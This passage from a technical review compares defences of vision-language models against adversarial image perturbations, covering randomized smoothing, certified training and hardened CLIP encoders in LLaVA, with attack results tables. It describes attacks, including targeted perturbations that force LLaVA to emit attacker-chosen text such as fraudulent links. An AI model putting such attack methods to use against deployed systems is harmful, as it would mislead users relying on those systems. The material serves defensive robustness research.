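This happens because Φ⁻¹ rises steeply as p approaches 1. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds about as much radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. Training methods have therefore come to favour easy images. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues found that all the specialised methods they tested, including the adversarial training of Salman and colleagues, did worse than plain noise training on hard images but made up for it on easy ones. When they discarded hard images during training, gave more weight to easy ones and searched for difficult noise, they got the best average certified radius yet reported on CIFAR-10.

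Of ten conference papers from 2020 to 2024 that customised their models and claimed state-of-the-art results, seven based the claim on this average alone. Certified accuracy at a stated radius, as in the table above, is harder to inflate in this way because an image counts once however large its radius is. But a gain at one radius can hide a loss at another. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the whole distribution of p over the test set, which lets readers calculate certified accuracy at any radius.

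### How much robustness the certificate misses

A smoothed classifier may be safe well beyond its certified radius. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) tested this in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* by attacking a smoothed ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet images. They used three black-box methods that use only the predicted class, with up to 2,000 queries per image. The successful perturbations were at least 30 times longer than the certified radii.

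That factor reflects both how conservative the proof is and how weak the attacks are, and the weakness of the attacks probably accounts for a good part of it. All three attacks use a binary search to find the boundary between two classes. A smoothed classifier that samples its vote gives random answers near the boundary, which misleads the search. Maho and colleagues found that the classifier resisted attacks better when it used fewer samples, whereas certification requires many. A larger σ hardly improved resistance and lowered accuracy. These results suggest that the randomness was confusing the attacker, and a white-box attacker can get around that by averaging over the noise. The white-box attack of Salman and colleagues narrowed the gap on CIFAR-10.

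Maho and colleagues also included an adversarially trained ResNet-50 in their comparison. However, they measured the average length of the perturbations the attacks needed, so the result cannot be converted into robust accuracy at a fixed ℓ2 budget.

The study shows that the usual definitions of an adversarial image don't account for classifiers whose answers vary from run to run, because the same image can fool such a classifier on some runs and not on others. It proposes counting an image as adversarial at level P if the deployed classifier gets it wrong with probability at least P. Raising P to 80% required only slightly larger perturbations.

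Part of the gap comes from statistics, and Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) try to close that part in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*. The usual procedure abstains whenever the leading class has less than half the votes. Yet the formula that includes the runner-up shows that a class with 45% of the votes is safe within a radius of 0.58σ if no other class has more than 10%. That formula requires confidence bounds on many classes at once, and splitting the error probability over ImageNet's 1,000 classes makes each bound loose. Delattre and colleagues put the rarely chosen classes into one group and split the error probability over a handful of groups instead. They also show that some earlier papers split it incorrectly, so the confidence levels stated in those papers did not hold.

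Delattre and colleagues say that better statistics do not explain the whole gap. The bound is already the best possible without knowledge of f, so closing the rest of the gap requires knowing something about f. They therefore use the base classifier's Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast its output can change as the image changes. The outputs of networks trained on noise tend to change slowly near typical images, and a certificate that takes this into account can have a larger radius. But computing the exact constant of a neural network is intractable, and the bounds that researchers can prove are often far too high. An estimate from sampled images is not a proven bound, so a radius that relies on one is not certified.

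### Certified training without noise

Another family of methods proves robustness by calculation instead of sampling. Interval bound propagation, which needs the least computation of these methods, starts from the range that each colour value can take within the ℓ∞ budget. It then computes lower and upper bounds on the value of each unit in the network, layer by layer. If the correct class has the highest score even in the worst case these bounds allow, no perturbation within the budget can change the answer.

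The ranges are usually too wide because interval arithmetic does not account for how the units depend on each other. If a unit subtracts a colour value from itself, the result is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −2ε to 2ε. Certified training includes such bounds in the training loss, so that the network learns weights that make them tight. Current methods combine PGD, which gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, with interval arithmetic, which gives an upper bound.

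Certified training usually lowers accuracy, and the best certified accuracy on standard benchmarks is far below the best robust accuracy. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) asked whether it can still improve robustness against actual attacks. Their most useful result is that adding interval bounds to the loss prevented catastrophic overfitting in adversarial training with a single gradient step. Single-step training takes much less compute than PGD training but is prone to this failure, in which the network becomes robust to the single-step attack while its accuracy under PGD collapses to about zero. With the bounds added, the single-step method matched or beat training with five PGD steps in a limited set of cases.

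At large ℓ∞ budgets on CIFAR-10, training on interval bounds alone outperformed training with ten PGD steps. The relative results of De Palma and colleagues improved on shallower networks and with longer training, so they would probably not carry over to an encoder as deep as CLIP's. Their experiments also use only ℓ∞ budgets, so the results do not belong in the ℓ2 comparison above.

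## Hardened CLIP encoders under successively stronger attacks

Training CLIP adversarially from scratch takes a lot of compute, so most groups fine-tune the vision encoder of a pretrained CLIP on perturbed images for an epoch or two. The resulting plug-in encoder replaces the original in an otherwise unchanged LLaVA. TeCoA, FARE and Sim-CLIP all work this way, usually with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 or 4/255, but train the encoder towards different targets.

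### What the encoder learns to match

TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), which Mao and colleagues published in 2023, treats CLIP as a classifier. The text encoder ψ stays fixed, and so does the sentence t_k for each of the K = 1,000 ImageNet classes. Training adjusts only the vision encoder φ, so that even the worst perturbed version z of an image x stays close to the sentence for its true class y:

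$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} -\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_k))}}$$

Mao and colleagues used only two PGD steps at a budget of 1/255. Ten steps and a different optimizer later turned out to work better, and *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) uses that version as its baseline.

In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) pointed out two weaknesses of TeCoA. Its loss uses only 1,000 sentences, so training can badly distort how the encoder represents anything that is not an ImageNet class. The loss also depends only on the direction of the image vector, so the encoder could scale each image's vector by a different factor without changing the loss, but LLaVA uses the vectors without normalizing them.

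Their own method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), uses neither text nor labels. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, φ_Org, and trains the new one to give every perturbed image the vector that the original gave the clean image:

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2^2$$

Schlarmann and colleagues ran this for two epochs on ImageNet with ten PGD steps per image, using about 0.2% of the compute of CLIP's original training.

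Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, replaced the squared distance with cosine similarity and compared the clean and perturbed images inside the encoder being trained:

$$L_{\text{Sim-CLIP}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\cos\big(\phi(z), \mathrm{sg}(\phi(x))\big) + \cos\big(\phi(x), \mathrm{sg}(\phi(z))\big)\Big]$$

The optimizer treats a vector marked sg (stop-gradient) as a constant. An encoder that gave every image the same vector would minimize this loss, and stopping the gradient is meant to prevent training from reaching that solution. FARE doesn't have this problem because its target is fixed.

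FARE measures squared distance between the encoder's output vectors, not between pixels, and for two vectors of length one this equals 2 minus twice the cosine. Hossain and Imteaj's argument that squared distance works poorly for high-dimensional vectors and favours pixel-level similarity over meaning is therefore unconvincing. The important differences are that Sim-CLIP ignores vector length, as TeCoA does, and that its loss includes no frozen copy of the original encoder. Only the starting weights, low learning rate and short training keep a Sim-CLIP encoder near CLIP.

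### Why FARE needs no retraining of LLaVA

LLaVA's projection and language model were trained on the original encoder's vectors, so a replacement has to produce nearly the same vectors for clean images. FARE's loss needs no separate term for this, because the clean image x is one of the permitted versions z. The distance between φ(x) and φ_Org(x) is therefore at most the square root of the loss. If training drives the loss towards zero, the new encoder's vectors for clean images converge to the original's.

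Schlarmann and colleagues also proved that closeness preserves CLIP's zero-shot classification. For any sentence t,

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_{\text{Org}}(x),\psi(t))\big| \;\le\; \frac{2\,\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2}{\max\big(\|\phi(x)\|_2,\ \|\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2\big)}$$

The inequality holds for any two image vectors, so φ(z) can replace φ(x). Computing FARE's inner maximum exactly would then give a single certificate that covers every possible set of class sentences. PGD finds only a lower bound on that maximum, so FARE's robustness is measured empirically but not certified.

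The theorem applies less directly to LLaVA, because FARE's loss compares one vector per image, the one CLIP matches with text, while LLaVA-1.5 takes in a grid of 576 vectors. The case for using FARE in LLaVA is therefore mostly empirical, and it is good on clean images. In the 2024 tests, LLaVA's captions for the COCO photograph collection had a CIDEr score of 115.5 with plain CLIP, 102.4 with FARE and 88.3 with TeCoA. FARE and TeCoA were both trained at 4/255.

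The match is still far from perfect. In later tests at higher resolution, FARE lowered LLaVA's accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in images, from 42.9% to 31.0%. It also made LLaVA more likely to misjudge whether an object was in the picture.

### A better search at the same budget

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, June 2026) reports the hardest test of these encoders so far. The test used LLaVA-1.5 with a 7-billion-parameter language model and 500 random images from each of two captioning and four question-answering datasets. FARE and Sim-CLIP originally used 224×224-pixel images, so Malik and colleagues retrained both at LLaVA-1.5's 336×336 resolution, with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

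Their weaker attack is a single run of APGD through the whole model. It takes 100 steps, computes in half precision (16-bit numbers), and tries to make one reference caption or answer improbable. APGD-Ensemble works in stages:

1. Run APGD in half precision against several reference captions or answers.
2. Set aside every image whose score has already dropped below a threshold.
3. Attack the remaining images again in single precision (32-bit numbers).

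The extra reference captions cover some of the rewordings that an attack on a single caption misses. The higher precision gives more accurate gradients but takes more compute, so it is used only on images still above the threshold. Images that fall below the threshold early are not attacked further, so even the final average may be somewhat higher than the worst case.

| Vision encoder | Test | Clean | APGD, 4/255 | APGD, 8/255 | APGD-Ensemble, 8/255 |
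|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | COCO captions (CIDEr) | 121.3 | 12.9 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| FARE | COCO captions (CIDEr) | 108.7 | 67.2 | 48.6 | 17.9 |
| Sim-CLIP | COCO captions (CIDEr) | 106.8 | 60.7 | 38.1 | 15.0 |
| Plain CLIP | Questions, average of four datasets | 54.5% | 14.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| FARE | Questions, average of four datasets | 48.5% | 30.9% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| Sim-CLIP | Questions, average of four datasets | 46.4% | 28.0% | 21.8% | 13.1% |

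The scores fall from left to right for two reasons. Between 4/255 and 8/255, the attacker gets a larger budget, which should hurt any model that isn't perfectly robust, and the encoders were trained at only 4/255. Doubling the budget lowered FARE's score by 19 CIDEr points. In the last column, the budget stays the same but the attacker searches better, which lowered FARE's score by another 31 points. The single APGD run had overstated FARE's robustness by those 31 points because it missed harmful perturbations.

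The published scores don't separate the effect of the extra references from that of the higher precision, but they suggest that the better search also matters at 4/255. Schlarmann and colleagues had already used a staged attack of this kind in 2024. FARE's caption score at 4/255 was 40.9 under that attack, compared with 67.2 under the single run in the table. The two figures come from encoders with different resolutions, so the gap is only a rough guide.

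FARE and Sim-CLIP beat plain CLIP in every attack column. This ranking is the best-supported result in the table, much more so than the size of the gain. On captions at 8/255, the stronger attack cuts FARE's lead over plain CLIP from 42 CIDEr points to 16, and Sim-CLIP's from 32 to 13. FARE's score under that attack is 17.9, about a sixth of its score on clean images and too low for anyone to rely on the captions.

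On question answering, by contrast, FARE's lead over plain CLIP grew slightly under the stronger attack, from 13.4 to 14.2 points. FARE's accuracy nearly halved, but plain CLIP's fell from 12.5% under the single APGD run to zero. Most of that 12.5% came from VQAv2, a large general question set on which plain CLIP had still scored 26%. The weaker attack had therefore overstated the robustness of both models by about the same amount.

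FARE is ahead of Sim-CLIP, the other hardened encoder, on both caption datasets. Its small lead on questions is less meaningful because it comes from VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. Under APGD-Ensemble, FARE scored 23.9% on VizWiz and Sim-CLIP scored 13.2%. On the other three question sets together, Sim-CLIP leads by 13.1% to 11.0%. With 500 images per set, sampling error alone is about 1.5 points on each figure.

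### How the earlier comparisons looked

Sim-CLIP's original evaluation had the opposite ranking. With both encoders trained at 4/255 and plugged into LLaVA, Hossain and Imteaj reported COCO scores under a 4/255 attack of 90.3 for Sim-CLIP and 83.5 for FARE. That FARE score is about twice the 40.9 that Schlarmann and colleagues had measured at the same budget. Plain CLIP also scored suspiciously high, at 13.5 compared with their 3.1. The Sim-CLIP evaluation most likely used a weaker attack, though other differences in the set-up may have contributed. Its clean scores are odd too, because two hardened encoders trained at 2/255 beat plain CLIP at captioning clean COCO images.

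Hossain and Imteaj reported 44.3 for Sim-CLIP and 41.6 for FARE at 8/255. Malik and colleagues retrained both encoders and found that FARE did better on captioning under both attacks. The retraining means this is not an exact replication, but the result is a good reason not to treat Sim-CLIP as an improvement on FARE.

The 2026 comparison with APGD-Ensemble did not include TeCoA. The latest staged attack on TeCoA is by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who retrained the older methods on COCO images in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*. At 4/255, LLaVA's COCO captions scored 32.9 with TeCoA, 45.2 with FARE and 4.1 with plain CLIP. FARE also outperformed TeCoA inside LLaVA in the 2024 results.

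### Forcing a chosen sentence

In a targeted attack, the chosen text might be a link to a fraudulent website or a false claim about vaccines. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six target texts on 25 images each, and counted an attack as successful only if the output contained the exact text. They ran APGD for 10,000 steps because the attack was much less successful with 500.

All 150 attacks worked against plain CLIP, even at 2/255. None worked at 4/255 against FARE or TeCoA trained at 4/255. When the two were trained at 2/255 instead, three of 150 attacks worked against FARE and five against TeCoA. Hossain and Imteaj used five other texts on 20 images each and got similar results. No attack at 4/255 worked against any of the three methods trained at that budget.

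None of the 150 attacks within FARE's training budget succeeded, but that doesn't justify Schlarmann and colleagues' conclusion that stealthy attacks of this kind "are no longer possible" once FARE replaces the original encoder. Even if the attacks were independent trials, zero successes would only rule out success rates above about 2%. More importantly, Malik and colleagues repeated the test at twice the training budget (8/255), with three target captions on 25 COCO images and again 10,000 steps, and most of the attacks on FARE succeeded.

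How much this matters in practice depends on whether a person looks at the images. Schlarmann and colleagues consider changes of 2/255 invisible and say an attentive user might notice changes of 4/255. A person is more likely to notice changes of 8/255, but nobody would see them if an automated system passed the images straight to a model.

A model can resist a targeted attack and still describe the picture incorrectly. In one example, the attacker used a photograph of a yellow train to try to make LLaVA tell people to sell their stocks. With TeCoA, LLaVA did not write the target text but described a yellow bus at a gas station, while with FARE it still described a yellow train. Hossain and Imteaj also scored the captions, and among encoders with no successful attacks, the average CIDEr ranged from 64.4 for TeCoA to 84.7 for Sim-CLIP.

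### Newer losses and the attacks they faced

Liu, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *AdPO*, let a language model take part in training the encoder. They borrowed preference optimization, a technique that teaches language models to favour one answer over another. A small version of LLaVA describes both the clean image x and a perturbed copy z. Its description of the clean image becomes the preferred answer y_w, and its description of the perturbed copy becomes the rejected answer y_l. The loss is

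$$-\log S\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid z)}\right)-\lambda\log\pi(y_w\mid z)$$

where π is the probability under the current model, π_ref the probability under the model before training, S the logistic function, and β and λ are constants. The first part makes the correct description of the clean image more likely and the wrong description of the perturbed image less likely. The last term trains the model to give the correct description when it sees the perturbed image. Only the encoder's weights change, so developers can move it to a larger model afterwards.

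During training, AdPO's PGD attack pushes the encoder's output vector away from the original without going through the language model. The encoder therefore learns to resist perturbations that shift this vector, which may not be the ones that most damage the generated text.

Liu, Gui and colleagues found that LLaVA with AdPO trained at 4/255 scored 47.8 on COCO under attack at 4/255, compared with 40.9 with FARE. AdPO also produced better captions for clean images (109.2, compared with 102.4). Their FARE and TeCoA scores for LLaVA exactly match those published in 2024, so they probably copied them. In that case, the comparison holds only if the new attack was as strong as the old one and the randomly chosen images were about as difficult.

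Malik and colleagues then ran APGD-Ensemble on AdPO at 4/255 and 8/255, on COCO and VQAv2. AdPO did better than FARE, though both had similarly limited robustness under this strong attack. The improvement is probably real but small compared with the performance both methods lose.

The method that Wang and colleagues propose, DAFT (dual adversarial fine-tuning), keeps FARE's loss and adds captions. For each perturbed image, it compares the correct caption t⁺ with the most similar wrong caption in the batch, t⁻:

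$$L_{\text{DAFT}} = \max\big(\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t^-))-\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t^+))+a,\ 0\big)+\gamma\,\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2^2$$

The first term is zero once the correct caption is closer than the wrong one by a margin a, which Wang and colleagues set to 0.2. The second term is FARE's squared distance, with weight γ = 0.5. The wrong caption must be a hard one. When they used the least similar caption in the batch instead, the first term quickly stopped contributing to training, and the encoder's robust accuracy on zero-shot classification was only 0.2%.

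The DAFT evaluation attacked LLaVA with APGD in two stages, first in half precision and then in single precision, using 1,000 images per dataset and budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. At 4/255, DAFT scored 48.1 on COCO captions, 2.9 points more than FARE, and averaged 24.5% accuracy on questions, compared with FARE's 23.6%. Malik and colleagues found that FARE and Sim-CLIP lost most of their caption scores at 8/255, twice the larger budget used for DAFT.

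DAFT's advantage is fairly consistent, since it led on five of the six datasets at 4/255. But that advantage is only about a tenth of the 31 points that FARE lost at 8/255 when the search improved. A slightly better attack could easily change the order if it worked better against one encoder than the other. Wang and colleagues also trained every method on COCO, so Flickr30k, a separate collection of captioned photographs, is a fairer test of captioning, and DAFT led there by 1.2 points.

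*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests another fine-tuning method against different attacks. It reports image–text retrieval results under three attacks, including ones that change the caption as well as the image, and compares the method's zero-shot classification with that of TeCoA and FARE. Success at these tasks is not evidence that LLaVA's captions would be robust, because an attacker there can send gradients through the language model and target many more outputs.

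### Does closeness to CLIP limit robustness?

Malik and colleagues attribute the low scores to the need to stay compatible with CLIP. A plug-in encoder must produce vectors that an unmodified LLaVA can use, and they believe this limits its robustness.

This may be because CLIP's vector for a clean image probably depends partly on faint patterns that an attacker can erase or fake within the budget. A robust encoder has to ignore those patterns, so it can't reproduce the original vector exactly, but FARE's loss still penalizes the difference.

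Their strongest evidence is an existing encoder of the same size as FARE's, adversarially pretrained on a web-scale collection of captioned images. With this encoder, LLaVA scored 53.1 on COCO captions under APGD-Ensemble at 8/255, about three times the 17.9 it scored with FARE. But unlike FARE, this encoder was not trained to match CLIP's vectors, and it also had far more adversarial training, so the comparison can't show which of these differences raised the score.

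Malik and colleagues also tested an encoder trained without CLIP and on little data, a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) trained adversarially on ImageNet alone. They trained LLaVA around it in the usual way. Under APGD-Ensemble it did worse than FARE, scoring 11.3 on COCO captions and 10.1% on questions, so avoiding CLIP's vectors is evidently not enough. But this encoder is smaller than FARE's and never learned from text, so its result doesn't refute the explanation.

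Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence by varying the closeness term while keeping the model and training data the same. Each figure below is an average under attack at 2/255.

| Training loss | Zero-shot classification | Captions (CIDEr) | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions only, no closeness term | 33.7% | 30.1 | 24.2% |
| Captions and weak closeness (γ = 0.1) | 36.4% | 38.3 | 29.5% |
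| Captions and medium closeness (γ = 0.5) | 38.9% | 41.5 | 30.1% |
| Captions and strong closeness (γ = 5) | 38.0% | 39.4 | 29.4% |
| Closeness only | 37.7% | 39.2 | 29.0% |

Letting the encoders move further from CLIP by lowering γ from 5 to 0.5 improved robustness slightly, but lowering it further reduced robustness on all three tasks. Part of the drop in captioning and question answering could come from LLaVA, which Wang and colleagues did not retrain for the looser encoders. That doesn't explain the drop in classification, which doesn't use LLaVA. In a short fine-tuning run on COCO, staying close to CLIP seems mostly to help, because it preserves what the encoder learned in CLIP's original training.

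Neither TeCoA nor Sim-CLIP has a loss term that keeps it close to the original CLIP, although Malik and colleagues describe Sim-CLIP as constrained in this way. Neither is more robust than FARE at captioning. Omitting the term does help TeCoA on ImageNet, which it was trained on. In the 2024 tests at 4/255, TeCoA classified 44.3% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 33.3% for FARE, but the two scored about the same on 13 other datasets (31.9% and 32.4%). Some of the ImageNet gain must come from training with labels, which FARE doesn't use.

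Closeness to CLIP may still limit an encoder that gets much more adversarial training, because it could learn good robust features of its own and would gain little from imitating CLIP. FARE's two epochs on ImageNet are probably too few to reach that point. A fair test would run the same large-scale adversarial training on one encoder with and without the closeness term, retrain LLaVA with each version, and attack both with APGD-Ensemble at 8/255.

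## Adversarial training at larger scale and through the whole model

AdvXLCLIP-L is the encoder that scored 53.1 on COCO captions under APGD-Ensemble. It belongs to AdvXL, a family of vision encoders that, unlike FARE, were trained on perturbed images from the start.

### Adversarial pretraining on captioned images

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, introduced AdvXL and trained vision transformers of up to a billion parameters on DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion captioned images from the web. These images have no class labels, so the captions take their place. A frozen text encoder from an earlier CLIP-style model turns each caption into a vector, and the vision encoder learns to match every perturbed image with its own caption. For a batch of n pairs, with image vectors h^I and caption vectors h^T scaled to length one, the loss is

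$$L = -\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i}\left[\log\frac{e^{h^T_i\cdot h^I_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{h^T_i\cdot h^I_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{h^I_i\cdot h^T_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{h^I_i\cdot h^T_j/\tau}}\right]$$

where τ is a learned constant. PGD perturbs the images to raise this loss, and training adjusts the vision encoder to lower it. The second term is essentially TeCoA's loss, except that the sentences are the captions in the batch instead of 1,000 fixed class names. The encoder therefore has to preserve whatever distinguishes one caption from another, which is much more than the class of the main object.

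Every PGD step adds a forward and a backward pass through the network, so adversarial training on billions of images would normally take too much compute. Wang, Li and colleagues pretrain on shrunken images with weak attacks, then finish with a short run on full-size images with stronger ones. They tested this with a small transformer on ImageNet. Shrinking the images from 224×224 to 112×112 pixels during pretraining saved three quarters of the compute and lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD from 54.5% to 52.5%. One PGD step in pretraining worked as well as three. Without the final run on full-size images, accuracy under attack was only 39.3%.

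Their largest model, which also had a final stage of training on ImageNet, classified 71.0% of ImageNet images correctly under AutoAttack at 4/255. The previous best was 59.6%, and the new model took about 15 times as much compute. It was trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations but still got 70.4% right at an ℓ2 budget of 2, partly because an ℓ2 change of length 2, spread evenly over a 336×336 image, moves each colour value by less than 1/255.

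In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) used a similar recipe to train an encoder called ΔCLIP. They mixed web captions with machine-written ones and trained in three stages at increasing resolution, the last with four PGD steps at 8/255. Training took about a week on a large cluster of Google TPUs. Under two versions of APGD at 4/255, ΔCLIP classified 60.0% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 42.5% for TeCoA and 35.4% for FARE.

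ΔCLIP's lead over FARE was far larger on some datasets unlike ImageNet. On photographs of car models, ΔCLIP got 88.0% right under attack and FARE got 12.7%. This pattern fits Wang, Xie and colleagues' suggestion that fine-tuning on ImageNet overfits the encoder to that dataset. But ΔCLIP did worse than FARE on satellite images, getting 5.0% right against FARE's 11.1%, so broad web data doesn't help on every dataset.

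### A linear test before retraining LLaVA

To use an encoder that doesn't imitate CLIP, a developer has to retrain LLaVA around it, which is expensive if the encoder turns out to be unsuitable. Malik and colleagues propose a cheaper test to run first. It freezes the hardened encoder φ_r and CLIP's encoder φ_c and learns a linear map W from one to the other, by minimizing

$$L_{\text{align}}(W) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big(1-\cos(\phi_c(x_i),\,W\phi_r(x_i))\big)$$

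over batches of B images. (The paper's appendix gives a squared distance instead of the cosine.) The hardened encoder followed by W can then stand in for CLIP's vision encoder and classify images using CLIP's class sentences. Malik and colleagues measured its zero-shot accuracy on several benchmarks under ten PGD steps at 1/255.

A linear map is a sensible choice because LLaVA's own projection is a very small network. If W can't recover what CLIP knows about an image, LLaVA may struggle to do so too. The map also limits how much robustness can be lost:

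$$\|W\phi_r(x+\delta)-W\phi_r(x)\| \;\le\; \|W\|\,\|\phi_r(x+\delta)-\phi_r(x)\|$$

Here ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. When the hardened encoder still represents a feature clearly, W doesn't have to stretch it much, and the encoder's stability carries over. If adversarial training has nearly erased the feature, W has to amplify the weak signal that remains, which also amplifies the attacker's changes.

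Two AdvXL encoders, AdvXL-H and the larger AdvXL-G, kept much of their accuracy in this test. Four encoders adversarially trained only on ImageNet did clearly worse. Malik and colleagues then put both AdvXL encoders and one of the four, a small ViT-B/16, into LLaVA, and the AdvXL encoders again did better.

That is weak evidence that the test is a predictor. There were only three encoders, two of them closely related, so many simpler measures, including robust accuracy on ImageNet, would have ranked them the same way. The AdvXL encoders also had an advantage, because they had learned to match the vectors of a CLIP-style text encoder. A better check would have been to put ConvNeXt-L, another of the four, into LLaVA, since ConvNeXt-L is a larger network but was never trained on captions.

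### Scores inside LLaVA

The scores below are averages over two captioning sets and four question-answering sets. Both attack columns use a budget of 8/255.

| Vision encoder | Captions: clean | APGD | APGD-Ensemble | Questions: clean | APGD | APGD-Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
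| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 54.3 | 20.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 19.1% | 10.1% |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 56.3 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 27.6% | 22.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 32.5% | 25.9% |

AdvXLCLIP-L's lead over FARE grows under the stronger attack, from 25 to 29 CIDEr points on captions and from 6.6 to 11.7 points on questions. If AdvXLCLIP-L had seemed robust mainly because the weaker attack worked poorly against it, the lead should have shrunk. Even so, a single APGD run overstated its captioning robustness by 22 points, and the model keeps less than half of its clean score under the ensemble.

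AdvXL-G is a much larger network than AdvXLCLIP-L but does worse in every column, probably because its training ended with a stage on ImageNet, which AdvXLCLIP-L skipped. Training on class labels does little to make an encoder keep letters legible, for example, and on questions about writing in clean images AdvXL-G scored 22.6% against 39.0% for AdvXLCLIP-L. The closest comparison between models of the same size also supports this explanation. Under the ensemble, AdvXL-H averaged 32.9 on captions, while AdvXLCLIP-H, a version without the ImageNet stage, averaged 44.2. AdvXLCLIP-H also scored about the same as plain CLIP on clean captions, at 100.0 against 100.3.

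Adversarial pretraining has drawbacks that don't show up in clean benchmark scores. Malik and colleagues measured how much COCO captioning scores fell between the mildest and most severe versions of common image corruptions. Under fog, plain CLIP lost 14% of its score, AdvXLCLIP-L lost 61% and FARE lost 84%. Under reduced contrast, plain CLIP lost 31% and both hardened encoders lost about 95%. AdvXLCLIP-L held up slightly better than plain CLIP against Gaussian noise. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025), an earlier study of large hardened encoders in LLaVA, gives examples of this sort of damage, with captions for a corrupted photograph that range from a kitchen with a white refrigerator and a window to a room with a window and a sink.

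Strong adversarial training therefore doesn't make a model robust to image changes in general. Fog and low contrast can shift many colour values by far more than 8/255. They may also weaken the large, clear patterns that an adversarially trained encoder relies on.

### Adversarial training through the language model

With any of these encoders, LLaVA's projection and language model have still seen only clean images. Malik and colleagues, like Wang, Xie and colleagues before them, therefore extended adversarial training to the rest of the model. The best version in the Malik study works as follows:

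1. Train the projection on clean captioned images, as usual, with the encoder and language model frozen.
2. Start LLaVA's second stage, instruction tuning, in which it learns to answer questions about images. For each batch, run three PGD steps at 4/255 to make the correct answers less likely. The gradients pass through the language model, the projection and the encoder to reach the image.
3. Update the projection and the language model to make the correct answers more likely for the perturbed images. Leave the encoder's weights unchanged.

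With ω for the weights of the projection and language model, p for the question and y for the answer, the second and third steps approximate

$$\min_{\omega}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,p,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; -\sum_{t}\log P_\omega\big(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x+\delta,\, p\big)\right]$$

This is Mądry and colleagues' objective with a full written answer in place of a class label. The training attack resembles the test attack, whereas FARE's training attack never involves the language model.

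| Encoder | Instruction tuning | Captions: clean | APGD-Ensemble, 8/255 | Questions: clean | APGD-Ensemble, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Ordinary | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Adversarial | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| Plain CLIP | Ordinary | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0.0% |
| Plain CLIP | Adversarial | 54.8 | 0.0 | 36.5% | 0.0% |

With AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial tuning is worthwhile for questions, where it raises scores by 4.3 points under attack and lowers them by 2.5 on clean images. The gain appears on all four question sets, so it is unlikely to be chance. On captions, tuning raises scores by 1.9 points under attack and lowers them by 4.0 on clean images. Most of the caption gain comes from COCO, and the 0.8-point gain on Flickr30k could easily be noise.

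Using more compute for this stage didn't help much. The captioning score under the ensemble was 42.1 with one PGD step in training, 43.5 with three and 42.7 with five. Also perturbing the images in the projection stage gave 42.0 on captions and 30.7% on questions.

Wang, Xie and colleagues got larger gains on VQAv2, the general question set, when they trained at a larger budget. They attacked their models with Schlarmann and colleagues' staged method, which APGD-Ensemble builds on.

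| LLaVA version | COCO: clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | VQAv2: clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| ΔCLIP, ordinary tuning | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
| ΔCLIP, adversarial tuning at 4/255 | 116.6 | 104.4 | 79.8 | 73.8% | 64.9% | 43.9% |
| ΔCLIP, adversarial tuning at 8/255 | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

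Most of the improvement over FARE again comes from the encoder. Tuning at 8/255 adds another 11 points on VQAv2 at that budget, but it lowers the clean caption score so much that the model does worse at 4/255 than with ordinary tuning. A developer therefore has to choose which attack budget to defend against.

ΔCLIP's scores are hard to compare with AdvXLCLIP-L's, although they look much higher, because they come from different studies. FARE scores 30.4 on COCO at 8/255 in the ΔCLIP study and 17.9 in the Malik study, which used different images and a retrained FARE encoder at higher resolution. ΔCLIP is also about twice the size of FARE's encoder and had already been trained at 8/255.

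### Why it fails on plain CLIP

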